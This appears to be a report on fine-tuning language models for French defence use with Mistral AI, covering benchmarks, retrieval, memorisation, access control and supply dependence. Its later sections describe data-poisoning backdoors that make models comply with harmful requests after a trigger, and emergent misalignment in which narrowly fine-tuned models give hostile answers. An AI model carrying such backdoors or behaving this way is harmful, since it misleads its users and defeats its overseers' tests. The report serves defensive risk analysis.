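Park and colleagues provide baselines from a test with 973 four-option multiple-choice questions and 2,638 questions that need a written answer. Another AI model graded the written answers. The table shows the main results. All the models except GPT-5, a large OpenAI model from August 2025, have about 8 billion weights.

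| Model | Multiple choice (percent correct) | Written answers (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting point | 72.04 | 56.02 |
| After continued pretraining | 78.52 | 60.68 |
| After supervised fine-tuning as well | 85.09 | 63.49 |
| After preference tuning as well (final model) | 86.02 | 64.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, its developer's own assistant version | 77.28 | 55.21 |
| Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, from Mistral | 77.80 | 53.49 |
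| Tulu-3-8B, a general assistant | 63.00 | 60.83 |
| GPT-5 | 92.18 | 72.29 |

The full process halved the share of wrong multiple-choice answers, from 28 to 14 percent. Some of that gain came from turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. The improvement over Qwen3-8B, which already had that general training, is about 9 percentage points. The gain in written answers is less certain. The final model scored 64.51, while Tulu-3-8B scored 60.83 without special military training. Park and colleagues took their general examples from the Tulu project, so those examples may account for part of the final model's score.

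GPT-5, which had no such adaptation, did better than the fine-tuned model on both parts. Park and colleagues also used GPT-5 to select the questions, which gave it an advantage, but its lead suggests that a much larger general model can beat a small specialised one.

EdgeRunner 20B was built from gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights. The company compared it with GPT-5 on four sets of questions, at three settings for how much reasoning the models do before answering. Each result below is EdgeRunner's, and a tie means the difference was not statistically significant.

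| Test set | Questions | Who wrote them | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | AI-assisted, with officers checking | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medic | 446 | AI-assisted, with officers checking | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | A former US Army cyber expert | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | AI-assisted, with officers checking | Loss | Win | Win |

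The company concluded that a small model can match GPT-5 on military tasks. Its model had three wins, seven ties and two losses against GPT-5, but the evidence is weaker than that record suggests. In the medium setting, EdgeRunner made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber questions, but this counted as a tie because there were only 142 questions. The company has kept the questions and absolute scores secret, citing national security, although US military staff may ask to audit them. It did not publish gpt-oss-20b's scores on the military questions, so its results do not show how much the fine-tuning helped.

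Both projects tested their models on questions similar to the ones used in training. Park and colleagues used the same AI process to generate training and test questions, and EdgeRunner adapted its training process to produce three of its four test sets. Both kept the test material separate from the training data, but the similarity could still give the models an advantage. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a military benchmark for AI safety, warns of a related problem, that questions may be easier for a model that generated them. EdgeRunner had no wins on the cyber set, the only one that a person wrote from scratch.

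Neither model lost much general ability. Park and colleagues report that the average score on general tests rose from 63.95 to 64.69, but the second figure includes a test they did not run on the starting model. On the five tests they ran on both models, the average fell slightly, to 63.44. EdgeRunner found one significant loss, in school mathematics at the low reasoning setting.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning helps a small model answer questions about military documents. They matter most for models that have to run on a laptop or in a vehicle. They are much weaker evidence about practical work such as planning and drafting, or about large models in data centres, which neither team fine-tuned.

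### When retrieval is the better choice

Fine-tuning is a poor way to supply facts that change. If the ministry replaced a regulation, a model fine-tuned on the old regulation might keep repeating it until engineers retrained the model. With retrieval, where the model looks up documents as it answers, a librarian could replace the document the same day.

A retrieval system first splits a library into passages and stores each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, it converts the question the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers. It often runs a keyword search as well, which works better for part numbers and rare abbreviations. It then puts the best passages into the prompt, and the model answers from them and can cite them.

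| Need | Usually better | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common abbreviations | Fine-tuning | They appear everywhere and seldom change |
| Layout and tone | Fine-tuning | Examples convey them better than a description |
| Current rules or stock levels | Retrieval | Staff can update the source at once |
| Answers with a source | Retrieval | The software can link to the passage |
| Documents that only some users may read | Retrieval | The software can check each user's permissions |

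Retrieval fails when the search finds the wrong passages. A system that interpreted MCO as a medical term could return hospital documents and summarise them accurately. Fine-tuning could reduce such mistakes, so the two methods work well together. EdgeRunner's product combines them. A user selects a document, asks a question and gets an answer with links to the relevant passages.

Before training anything, an organisation should also try putting a glossary and a sample report in the prompt. With a capable model, that may be enough.

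### Illustration: drafting a procurement document

Thierry says one purpose of Mistral's partnership with the ministry is to draft arms contracts, but how this is done is not public. The following example is invented.

A buyer might need three years of maintenance for 40 field generators at two bases. French buyers usually put the technical requirements in one document and the administrative terms, such as payment and penalties, in another. A general model can write a technical document that looks right but wrongly includes payment terms, or omits the rules for contractors entering a military site.

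Engineers could fine-tune the model on 2,000 past requests paired with the documents that the ministry's lawyers approved. The model would learn which clauses appear in almost every maintenance contract, their usual order and their wording. Retrieval would supply the generators' manual and the current procurement rules. Every two years, the EU revises the contract values above which its procurement rules apply, so a model relying on what it learned from 2025 contracts could easily give an outdated figure.

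The contracting officer would still have to check the quantities, deadlines and legal references. To test whether fine-tuning had helped, the ministry could give the fine-tuned model and the original the same 100 new requests and the same retrieval system, then count the missing clauses and the lawyers' corrections for each. If the original did nearly as well, the fine-tuned model would hardly be worth maintaining.

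### Illustration: summarising a field report

Suppose a patrol sends a shorthand message at 14:30. One of its VABs (French armoured vehicles) has broken down, and two soldiers have minor injuries. The patrol has seen three vehicles heading north and thinks they are hostile. A nearby bridge looks too damaged for heavy vehicles. The brigade staff want a four-line summary.

A general model might write that three hostile vehicles are heading north, stating the patrol's guess as fact. Engineers could fine-tune the model on reports from past exercises, paired with summaries by experienced officers. Those summaries would separate observations from guesses, copy times and map references exactly, and note any missing information. The model would not need to have learned anything about this patrol, because the message contains all the facts.

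Retrieval could add the bridge's official load limit, with its date and source. The system would have to show that this figure predates the patrol's report, or a commander might send a heavy vehicle over a damaged bridge.

Officers evaluating the summaries would need to count invented, missing and altered facts separately. If they used a single average for quality, many well-written sentences could offset a wrong map reference, an error that could get someone killed.

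### Mistral's Forge service

Mistral AI announced Forge, a service for training models on a customer's own data, on 17 March 2026. *Mistral Debuts Forge to Bridge Enterprise AI Data Gap* says it is intended for corporations and governments. The product page, Mistral AI's *Forge*, lists every method described above, from data preparation and continued training to supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and LoRA. The page also lists reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training favours those that score well. Forge also tests whether a new version of a model does worse than the last and lets customers return to an earlier version.

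Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, said in VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* that supervised fine-tuning alone takes a customer only as far as a proof of concept. Mistral has an interest in selling more than that, but Park and colleagues' results give the claim some support. Their model scored 80.26 percent on the multiple-choice questions with supervised fine-tuning alone and 86.02 percent with the full process.

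Customers can run Forge in their own data centres. In that case, Mistral charges a licence fee but nothing for computing. It also offers help with preparing data, and "forward-deployed scientists" who work alongside the customer's team. Salamanca said that Mistral sees none of the data when customers train on their own machines. A Mistral scientist working with the customer's team might well see some, so a defence ministry would want scientists with the right security clearance.

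Forge's named customers include DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation, but not the French ministry. Mistral launched Forge three months after the framework agreement took effect. The agreement covers services as well as models, so the ministry may be able to order Forge under it, but nothing public shows that it has.

### GenIAl and the missing French results

GenIAl, the office assistant on the ministry's Intradef network, already had an adapted chat model before the agreement with Mistral. AMIAD produced this model, which the ministry calls "coloured". The assistant's development dates to 2022, and its gradual rollout to staff began in December 2024 (Ministère des Armées, *GenIAl.intradef*, 2025).

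The word suggests that AMIAD fine-tuned an existing model on ministry text, but the ministry has not described the method or named the base model. It could be one of Mistral's, but this is a guess based on Mistral being the best-known French developer publishing weights at the time. The ministry planned to keep improving the model, offer specialised assistants for different professions and connect GenIAl to its other software.

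GenIAl is meant for all staff of the Ministère des Armées, but it was still being deployed in February 2025. The ministry did not say how many people were using it.

The Atomic Energy Commission, one of the bodies covered by the framework agreement, is more open about its supplier. Its experimental platform, Maïa, offers Mistral's models to the commission's 22,000 staff (CEA, 2026). Maïa is not evidence of orders under the ministry's contract, because the commission has a separate agreement with Mistral, which it renewed in June 2026 after more than two years of working with the company.

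Neither the ministry nor Mistral has published test results for GenIAl's adapted model or for any Mistral model fine-tuned on French defence data. It is also not public whether the promised fine-tuning has begun. AMIAD may well have its own results, because Rondepierre told the Assemblée nationale that it audits outside tools to check that they are secure and behave as intended. It could publish scores on an unclassified test from before and after fine-tuning without revealing secrets. The foreign results are a poor substitute because they come from small models and mostly American documents in English.

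## What training on defence data puts at risk

Mistral AI's product page *Custom model training* promotes fine-tuning as a way to put expert knowledge "directly into weights". This is also a danger for a defence ministry, because someone who copies the weights may carry secrets out of a secure site. A LoRA adapter that adds 0.39 percent to the weights of a 24-billion-weight model takes up only about 190 megabytes, so it would fit on a memory stick.

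The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises organisations to assume that anyone with access to a trained model could extract its training data (*Security recommendations for a generative AI system*, 2024). This is a cautious planning assumption, and experiments give a better idea of how much data can be extracted, and when.

### Memorisation

A model has memorised a piece of training text if it can reproduce the text exactly or nearly exactly and could not have worked it out from general knowledge. Training encourages memorisation because it rewards correct predictions, and a model can only predict a phone number by remembering it. Military files are full of similar details, such as names, radio frequencies and map references.

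Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often a secret has to appear before a model reproduces it. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, some once and others up to 50 times, in the fine-tuning data of four models with roughly 1 to 2 billion weights. They then gave each model the words that came just before a secret and checked whether the output included that secret.

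| Model | Recovered at a lower repetition | Recovered at a higher repetition |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.4% at 5 times | 94.7% at 20 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 46.9% at 5 times | 88.1% at 10 times |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.7% at 20 times | 61.7% at 50 times |
| VaultGemma-1B | 6.3% at 20 times | 45.8% at 50 times |

Each level of repetition had used different secrets, so the team also tested Gemma-2-2B with the same 50 secrets at every level. They recovered none of the secrets when each appeared once, 36 percent when each appeared five times and 98 percent when each appeared 50 times. The figures are alarming, but the set-up favoured leakage because one of the models' training tasks was to pick out and repeat personal details.

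A study of hospital records had milder results. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 12 billion weights on German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the input documents but never in the target answers. In the strictest test, the fine-tuned models completed between 1 and 40 names correctly, about as many as the original models, which had not been trained on the records. A looser test counted any name from the records, even if it was the wrong one. On that test, matches for one model with 3 billion weights rose from 945 to 4,803 after fine-tuning, though another's fell.

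Repetition explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the hospital model produced names, whereas it had a very large effect in the first study. The most likely reason is that Noor and colleagues trained their models to produce the secrets, while the hospital models only received them as input. If so, continued pretraining on an archive is probably riskier than supervised fine-tuning on answers that somebody has checked for secrets, because continued pretraining trains the model to predict every token of every document, including the secrets.

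LoRA may not do much to prevent leaks of training data. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reported that GPT-2 models fine-tuned with LoRA copied almost none of their training data, even when it was heavily repeated, while fully fine-tuned models copied more. But Noor and colleagues also used LoRA, and two of their four models leaked most of the secrets that appeared ten times or more. The GPT-2 study tested for copied or paraphrased passages, and an adapter may be too small to store many of those but still large enough to store short secrets such as phone numbers.

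The risk could be greater with larger models. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation grows with model size when training changes the weights, although the larger hospital models did not consistently leak more after fine-tuning than before. None of these tests involved a model close to the size of Mistral Large 4. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that data memorised in fine-tuning often survives a further round of training on human preferences, so engineers cannot rely on later training to remove it.

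### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to predict text they were trained on better than similar text they weren't. The attacker must already have the document, but a foreign intelligence service could still use a positive result to confirm that a leaked French plan is genuine, or to discover that France has intercepted one of the service's own messages.

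Fine-tuned models are easier targets for membership inference attacks. These attacks often fail against large models trained on the web, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains, but fine-tuning uses far less data and often goes over it several times, which leaves a stronger trace. The attacker may not need the model's weights. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works without them. To make these attacks harder, ANSSI recommends that systems return only text to their users, without the probabilities behind it.

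The same technique is not a good way for a security team to find the secrets most likely to leak. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one test used by Noor and colleagues scored above 0.96 at recognising training examples in several models, but 0.544 at predicting which of those examples the model would reveal. The ministry would have to try to extract secrets from its own models, and even if those attacks failed, others might succeed.

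### One model, two units

A model trained on defence data could reveal a secret to the wrong person without any attack. Suppose engineers fine-tune one model on the files of a transport regiment and an intelligence unit, and about thirty of the intelligence reports mention that a French team watches a road from a certain farm. A transport officer, who has the right clearance level but no need to know about the team, asks which places a convoy should avoid, and the model recommends avoiding the farm.

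The model has not quoted a document or given a reason, so the officer can't know that the advice is based on secret information. The officer may then name the farm in an order that goes to fifty drivers.

An ordinary document system would have checked the officer's permissions before opening the intelligence unit's folder. A fine-tuned model cannot make that check, because both units' files adjusted the same weights and nobody can restrict access to what came from one of them. ANSSI states that the way neural networks are built prevents organisations from managing users' access rights to training data, and it strongly recommends training a model only on data its users may legitimately see. Applied strictly, this recommendation would limit a ministry-wide model to files that everyone in the ministry may read.

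Filtering the model's answers is a weak substitute. A filter could block the farm's name only if someone had put the farm on a list of secrets, and that list would be very sensitive. The filter would also miss an answer that described the farm without naming it.

The Pentagon has the same problem. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train models on classified data. According to the summary in daily.dev's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, experts thought leaks to the public internet were manageable and were more worried about information passing between departments with different clearances.

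### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | Each group's files affect only its own model | A full model for every group |
| Separate adapters | Each group's files affect only its own adapter | Upkeep, and software that must always pick the right one |
| Retrieval with access checks | Secrets stay out of the weights | Accurate permissions on every document |
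| Differential privacy | Any single record has limited influence on the weights | Lower accuracy and harder training |

Separate models give the cleanest protection but quickly become too numerous to manage. Five compartments of secret information allow 31 combinations of access, and a user cleared for three compartments would want a model trained on exactly those three.

Adapters need only a fraction of that storage. AdapterSwap, described in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), trains one adapter per access level and combines the ones a user is entitled to, so five compartments need five adapters. Someone still has to retrain all of them whenever the base model changes, and *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the computing and maintenance work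 grows steeply as roles multiply. The software that selects the adapters also becomes a target. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) proposes unlocking each adapter with a key, but acknowledges that this controls which adapter answers and doesn't change what the adapter has learned. People who share an adapter therefore still have access to the same secrets.

Retrieval avoids most of this. When the transport officer asked a question, the system would search only the files open to that officer, so the report about the farm would never reach the model. This protection depends on accurate permissions, though, and a ministry archive probably contains plenty of documents with markings that are wrong or out of date. It can also fail if engineers later retrain the model on users' questions and its answers, because whatever retrieval supplied to a cleared user may end up in weights that everyone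 shares. ANSSI therefore advises organisations to reconsider access rights at every retraining.

Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on any one record. During training, the software caps the size of each example's correction to the weights and then adds random noise. In the formal definition, take two training sets that differ by one record, and any set of possible outcomes *S*:

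P(outcome in *S* with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in *S* without it) + δ

A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Noor and colleagues used an ε of 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, the guarantee would allow an outcome to be 148 times as likely with the record as without it. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a secret appears in 50 records, ε is multiplied by 50, which makes the guarantee practically worthless, and an operation of any size generates far more than 50 documents.

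The method did much better in the experiment than the guarantee required. The researchers made 9,600 attempts across all four models and every level of repetition, and recovered no secrets. Capping the corrections without adding noise was unreliable. It delayed leakage in some models, but LLaMA-3.2-1B still leaked every secret that appeared 50 times.

The method made the models much less capable. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 87 to 74 percent for Gemma-2-2B and from 79 to 47 percent for LLaMA-3.2-1B. VaultGemma-1B fell to 32 percent, about the score expected from guessing among three possible answers. A ministry fine-tuning a model for military work would not want to lose that much ability. Szep and colleagues got more consistent results by training the finished model to withhold names, but engineers need good examples of what to hide.

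It is probably most sensible to fine-tune models on documents that every user may read, to teach them abbreviations, formats and style, and to use retrieval for secret facts. These are also the uses each method is best suited to. Neither Mistral nor the ministry has said whether they work this way.

### Whether the weights are classified

In its guide, ANSSI treats an AI model as having the same sensitivity as the data used to design and train it, and asks organisations to choose its hosting accordingly. By that principle, weights fine-tuned on Secret files, and every backup of those weights, need the same protection as the files. However, the guide is general advice for companies and public bodies. It is not publicly known whether the ministry formally marks weights as classified, though it probably does.

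Under this rule, one Très Secret report among 10,000 less sensitive documents would raise the whole model to Très Secret and make it unavailable to most of its intended users. Removing the report afterwards would not help, because its influence would remain in the weights. Engineers would have to go back to a copy saved before the model was trained on the report and train again without it. Lowering the classification based on tests would be hard to justify, because tests are poor predictors of what a model will leak.

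The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a similar American plan to train models inside accredited data centres, where company staff would need security clearance for access. Until then, models could process classified data there but could not be trained on it.

Mistral's standard terms fit classified weights poorly. For customer-run machines, they require a customer that suspects a leak of the weights to notify the company immediately and describe when it happened, what was affected and what the impact was. The ministry could hardly share those details about a model trained on secret files, so it has presumably agreed different terms.

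### Poisoned documents

An attacker can also plant text in the training data to change how a model behaves, which is called data poisoning. A poisoned model may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt includes a particular trigger, so the model can pass every ordinary test.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about as many documents to poison a large model as a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every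 model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data.

Those experiments covered pretraining, which Mistral does before the ministry gets involved. The team also tested fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern.

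So the principle also applies to fine-tuning, and a bigger archive does little to reduce the effect of poisoned examples. The figure of 250 is specific to one simple attack on pretraining, and other behaviours may take more examples or fewer. In earlier work that Souly and colleagues cite, 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. A similar attack on a military model could quietly bias its assessments against a particular supplier or ally. Souly and colleagues did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive a developer's later safety training, but they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one such backdoor.

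It is harder for an adversary to get documents into a defence archive than to edit a web page. But intelligence services collect foreign websites, emails and captured files, so their archives contain a lot of text the adversary wrote. An insider or a contractor could add more.

ANSSI recommends checking the digital signatures or fingerprints of training files throughout the process. This detects changes made after a file is approved, but not a document that was already poisoned when it arrived. Using collected foreign material only for retrieval, not for training, would remove the most obvious route for poisoning, although a retrieved document can also mislead a model. ANSSI's rule that generative AI should not carry out critical actions without human approval would limit the damage from a backdoor, but it is harder to follow in a robotic combat unit than in an office.

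### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage a model's behaviour even when nobody has tampered with the data. The better-established problem is that it weakens refusals, which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 can happen even with harmless training examples. A ministry would want to remove some refusals, since a model that won't discuss explosives is of little use to an engineer regiment. But it would want to choose which ones to remove and keep others, such as refusing to help an insider hide a theft.

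A stranger risk is emergent misalignment, which *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes as broad but uneven misbehaviour after training on a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave some hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

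That experiment is uncomfortably close to some military work. A cyber unit might well fine-tune a model on code that exploits weaknesses, and a planning staff might well use examples of deception. It is unknown whether such data would have the same effect, but the control experiment suggests that examples with a clear, legitimate purpose are safer.

Later studies disagree about how common the problem is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it robust across model families, sizes and training methods, down to the smallest possible adapters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, concentrated among those with more than 200 billion weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it fragile. A handful of good examples seemed to cure it, but they differed in length from the bad ones. When the researchers matched the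 lengths, the models could be made to misbehave again.

The disagreement is partly about whether it is enough to show that the effect can occur in many models, which is easier than showing that it occurs every time. The link with model size is more worrying for the ministry. If it holds beyond the models tested, a fine-tuned Large 4, with its trillion weights, would be at greater risk than the small models that military researchers have published on.

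Stopping training earlier is the most practical remedy so far. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models generally learn the task before bad behaviour appears, and in most cases stopping early prevented the problem while keeping over 90 percent of the model's performance on the task. Where engineers could not inspect intermediate versions, training in smaller steps removed about three quarters of the bad behaviour. Mistral's training service keeps intermediate versions, so the ministry could stop training early, provided it tests for bad behaviour as well as military knowledge.

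Other remedies have drawbacks. Inoculation means openly asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model does not adopt it as a general habit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes inoculated models that still misbehaved when given certain prompts. It also covers a study in which three common remedies reduced the misbehaviour but left some that appeared only in particular contexts, a few of them entirely innocent. A fine-tuned model could therefore pass a short test and still misbehave in use.

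### What an air gap leaves

Cutting a computer off from the internet keeps foreign attackers from querying the model and makes it much harder to steal the weights. It does not stop authorised users, such as the transport officer or an employee with a memory stick. It also does not keep out poisoned documents, which arrive with the rest of the archive. As ANSSI points out, training is part of the finished system's supply chain, so compromised training data means a compromised model wherever the model runs. Emergent misalignment can occur without any outsider's involvement.

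Some models are also meant to leave the secure site, such as the embedded models in Mistral's research with the ministry. If engineers fine-tuned one on secret data and an enemy captured the vehicle carrying it, the enemy could query the model indefinitely. Encryption and self-erasing hardware would help, but it would be safer to keep secrets out of the training data of any model that will be used on the battlefield.

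### Who owns the adapted weights

The ministry's contract presumably settles who owns the fine-tuned weights, but its terms are secret. Mistral's standard terms show what the ministry would have had to negotiate.

Under Mistral AI's terms for models supplied through partners, the customer keeps its training data and owns the model's answers, but the definition of those answers excludes weights. Mistral also keeps ownership of its products and any modifications to them, except for developments the customer itself makes to customise a product. An adapter trained by the ministry's own engineers would probably fall under this exception, but one trained by Mistral's scientists might not. It is also unclear what happens when someone permanently merges an adapter into the model. Keeping adapters as separate files would make the ministry's claim to them easier to defend.

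The base model's licence also affects whether a model trained on defence data can be put into service. The licence for Large 4 allows further training and internal use. Mistral AI's research licence, which covers some of its other models, restricts modified versions to research, no matter who made them, so a model built on one of those could not go into service without a separate agreement.

Whether Mistral can reuse data is a separate question from who owns it. In May 2026, Mistral's ordinary commercial terms ruled out training on customers' data with five exceptions, including feedback and the use of experimental models, and gave it a permanent licence in those cases (ConductAtlas' *Training Data License and Opt-Out Carve-Outs* reproduces the clause). Mistral rewrote the rules in August, and under a September revision customers automatically accept most changes if they keep using a product,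 according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*. The terms for partner-supplied models rule out training on customers' data altogether.

An armed force would need a fixed prohibition that covers both the documents and the fine-tuned weights, because Mistral could otherwise learn from the weights without seeing the documents. No contract can stop Mistral's engineers from remembering which methods worked, but that knowledge need not contain any secrets, and it is probably part of what the company gains from the deal.

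## What France still depends on

A ministry that owns its computers and holds a copy of a model still needs the companies that made them. How much this matters depends on which of three goals France has in mind:

- control over data, meaning that no outsider can read what the forces put into the model;
- continuity of service, meaning that the model keeps working if a supplier or a foreign government withdraws;
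- independence of supply, meaning that France can replace and improve the whole system without foreign consent.

Running Mistral's models on ministry-run machines would give the forces good control over their data. They could also keep running the models for as long as the machines last, provided the contract lets the ministry keep using the weights. This arrangement would do very little to make France independent of foreign suppliers, and Mistral has not promised that it would. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a National Assembly inquiry under oath on 12 May 2026 that Europe "obviously" could not compete in AI without depending on non-European companies, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026).

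### Chips, software and servers

Mistral and the French armed forces ministry both rely on Nvidia chips. In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million from seven banks to buy 13,800 of them for a data centre near Paris, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The ministry's supercomputer, Asgard, also runs on Nvidia chips.

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. The fast memory beside each chip comes mainly from South Korea. France could therefore lose its supply through an American decision or through a war over Taiwan, even if the United States were on France's side in that war.

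Ordinary shortages are a more likely problem. Mensch told the inquiry that the industry was short of chips, memory, motherboards, hard disks and the helium that chip factories use. A defence ministry that wants a few hundred chips is a small customer compared with the American cloud companies and may have to wait.

Most AI programs use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's own programming software. Open-source tools can now run many language models on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, so the ministry could switch. Its engineers would need to rewrite any code that relied on CUDA and repeat their tests of speed and accuracy. Buying from both companies protects the ministry against a shortage or a price rise at one of them, but because AMD is also American, it offers hardly any protection against US government restrictions.

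Servers are easier to replace. Bull, a French supercomputer maker, can build them, though it would still use American AI chips. The French State agreed in 2025 to buy Bull from its parent company, Atos. SiPearl, another French company, designs general-purpose processors for European supercomputers, but these would not replace Nvidia's chips for running a large language model. SiPearl also relies on TSMC to make its processors.

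### What American export rules could stop

The US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced AI chips and related software and technical know-how. Its rules apply to the product as well as the seller, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan to an American design can still need an American licence. If the US government applied these rules to France, it could cut off new chips and servers, spare parts, software updates and help with repairs.

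The US export controls on advanced chips introduced in 2022 were aimed mainly at China, and at the end of 2025 French buyers generally needed no licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world while exempting 18 allies, including France. The Trump administration dropped it in May, days before companies had to comply. France would have kept its access under either policy, but the episode shows that an administration can change the list of trusted countries without a vote in Congress.

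Allies cannot count on an exemption from US restrictions. In June 2026 the United States limited foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models, according to Landauro and Howcroft's September Reuters report, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Euronext describes the measure as a pause. A customer that rents access to a model can lose it overnight, while a chip is harder to take back once delivered.

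In the mid-1960s the United States blocked sales of powerful Control Data computers to France's Atomic Energy Commission because it opposed the French nuclear weapons programme. The commission is now among the bodies that can place orders under Mistral's agreement.

### New supply and installed machines

If the United States banned chip exports to France, officers could at first keep using models on ministry computers as before, because the installed chips would still work and the model weights would stay in place. The effects would come later, as parts failed and newer models needed more powerful hardware.

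While training a model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed more than half to the chips or their memory. If each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing chips at a rate of about 10 percent a year. Many such faults clear after a restart, so the actual rate was probably much lower.

If the ministry had 800 chips and lost 5 percent of them each year without replacing any, about 620 would still work after five years. Keeping 80 spares would hold the number at 800 for about two years. At Mistral's price of roughly $60,000 each, the spares would cost about $4.8 million, a modest sum for a defence ministry, but they would go out of date.

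| If American supply stopped | At once | After several years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Installed ones keep working, but orders stop | Failures reduce capacity, and newer models may not fit |
| Chip software | Installed versions keep working | Security flaws accumulate and new models may need newer versions |
| Technical support | Engineers handle faults themselves | Some faults may become impossible to repair |
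| Mistral's models | The ministry's copies keep working | Mistral trains fewer new ones, because it needs the same chips |

The last row means that the ministry could not fully protect itself by stockpiling its own parts, because it would also need Mistral to have enough chips to keep training models.

Disabling machines that France already has would require a way to reach them. American lawmakers proposed in 2025 that exported chips be able to report their location, which led to worries about remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches. Even if one did, a command sent over the internet would not reach an air-gapped computer such as Asgard. A more ordinary danger is that software licences expire, which the ministry could avoid by buying permanent licences or using open-source software.

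### Who owns Mistral

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). The American investment firm PSG Equity, already a shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. According to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026), the European Commission set up that fund so that the continent's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad.

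BlackRock's funds, the investment firm Advent and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also invested for the first time. Existing shareholders that put in more money included Nvidia, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and several American venture capital firms.

The announcements did not give individual stakes, and Samsung did not disclose its own, according to MLex's *Samsung invests in Mistral AI, adopts its AI systems for chipmaking* (2026). New shares worth €3 billion in a company worth €21 billion come to about 14 percent. Samsung bought only part of the round, so it holds less than that unless it also bought shares from existing owners.

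ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025, with 11 percent, according to École Polytechnique (2025). AFP reported that Mistral said at the time its three founders kept majority control, but they may no longer have it. If they had just over half the votes then, the new shares would have reduced their share of the votes to about 43 percent, unless their shares carry extra votes or they have some other arrangement.

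Asked about an American takeover, Mensch told the inquiry in May that Mistral would gladly have taken European money if there had been any, and that venture capital firms held less than 30 percent of the company. American venture firms therefore do not control Mistral through their shares alone. But shareholders' agreements can give a minority investor a veto over particular decisions, and Mistral's are not public.

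SecNumCloud qualification caps non-European shareholders' combined holdings at 39 percent, which could matter if Mistral wanted to qualify its own data centres. The venture firms' diluted share plus up to 14 percent for new investors comes close to that limit, before counting older corporate investors such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Much of the new money was European, so the non-European total may be comfortably lower. The cap would affect the ministry only if it rented computing from Mistral.

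### Microsoft as a customer

Microsoft has gained influence over Mistral mainly by becoming a customer. In July 2026 it made a multibillion-dollar commitment to use Mistral's computing capacity. Euronext reports that Microsoft took no new stake as part of that deal, and Landauro and Howcroft report that it did not join the September funding round either. Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's latest chips, according to the joint announcement by Microsoft and Mistral (2026).

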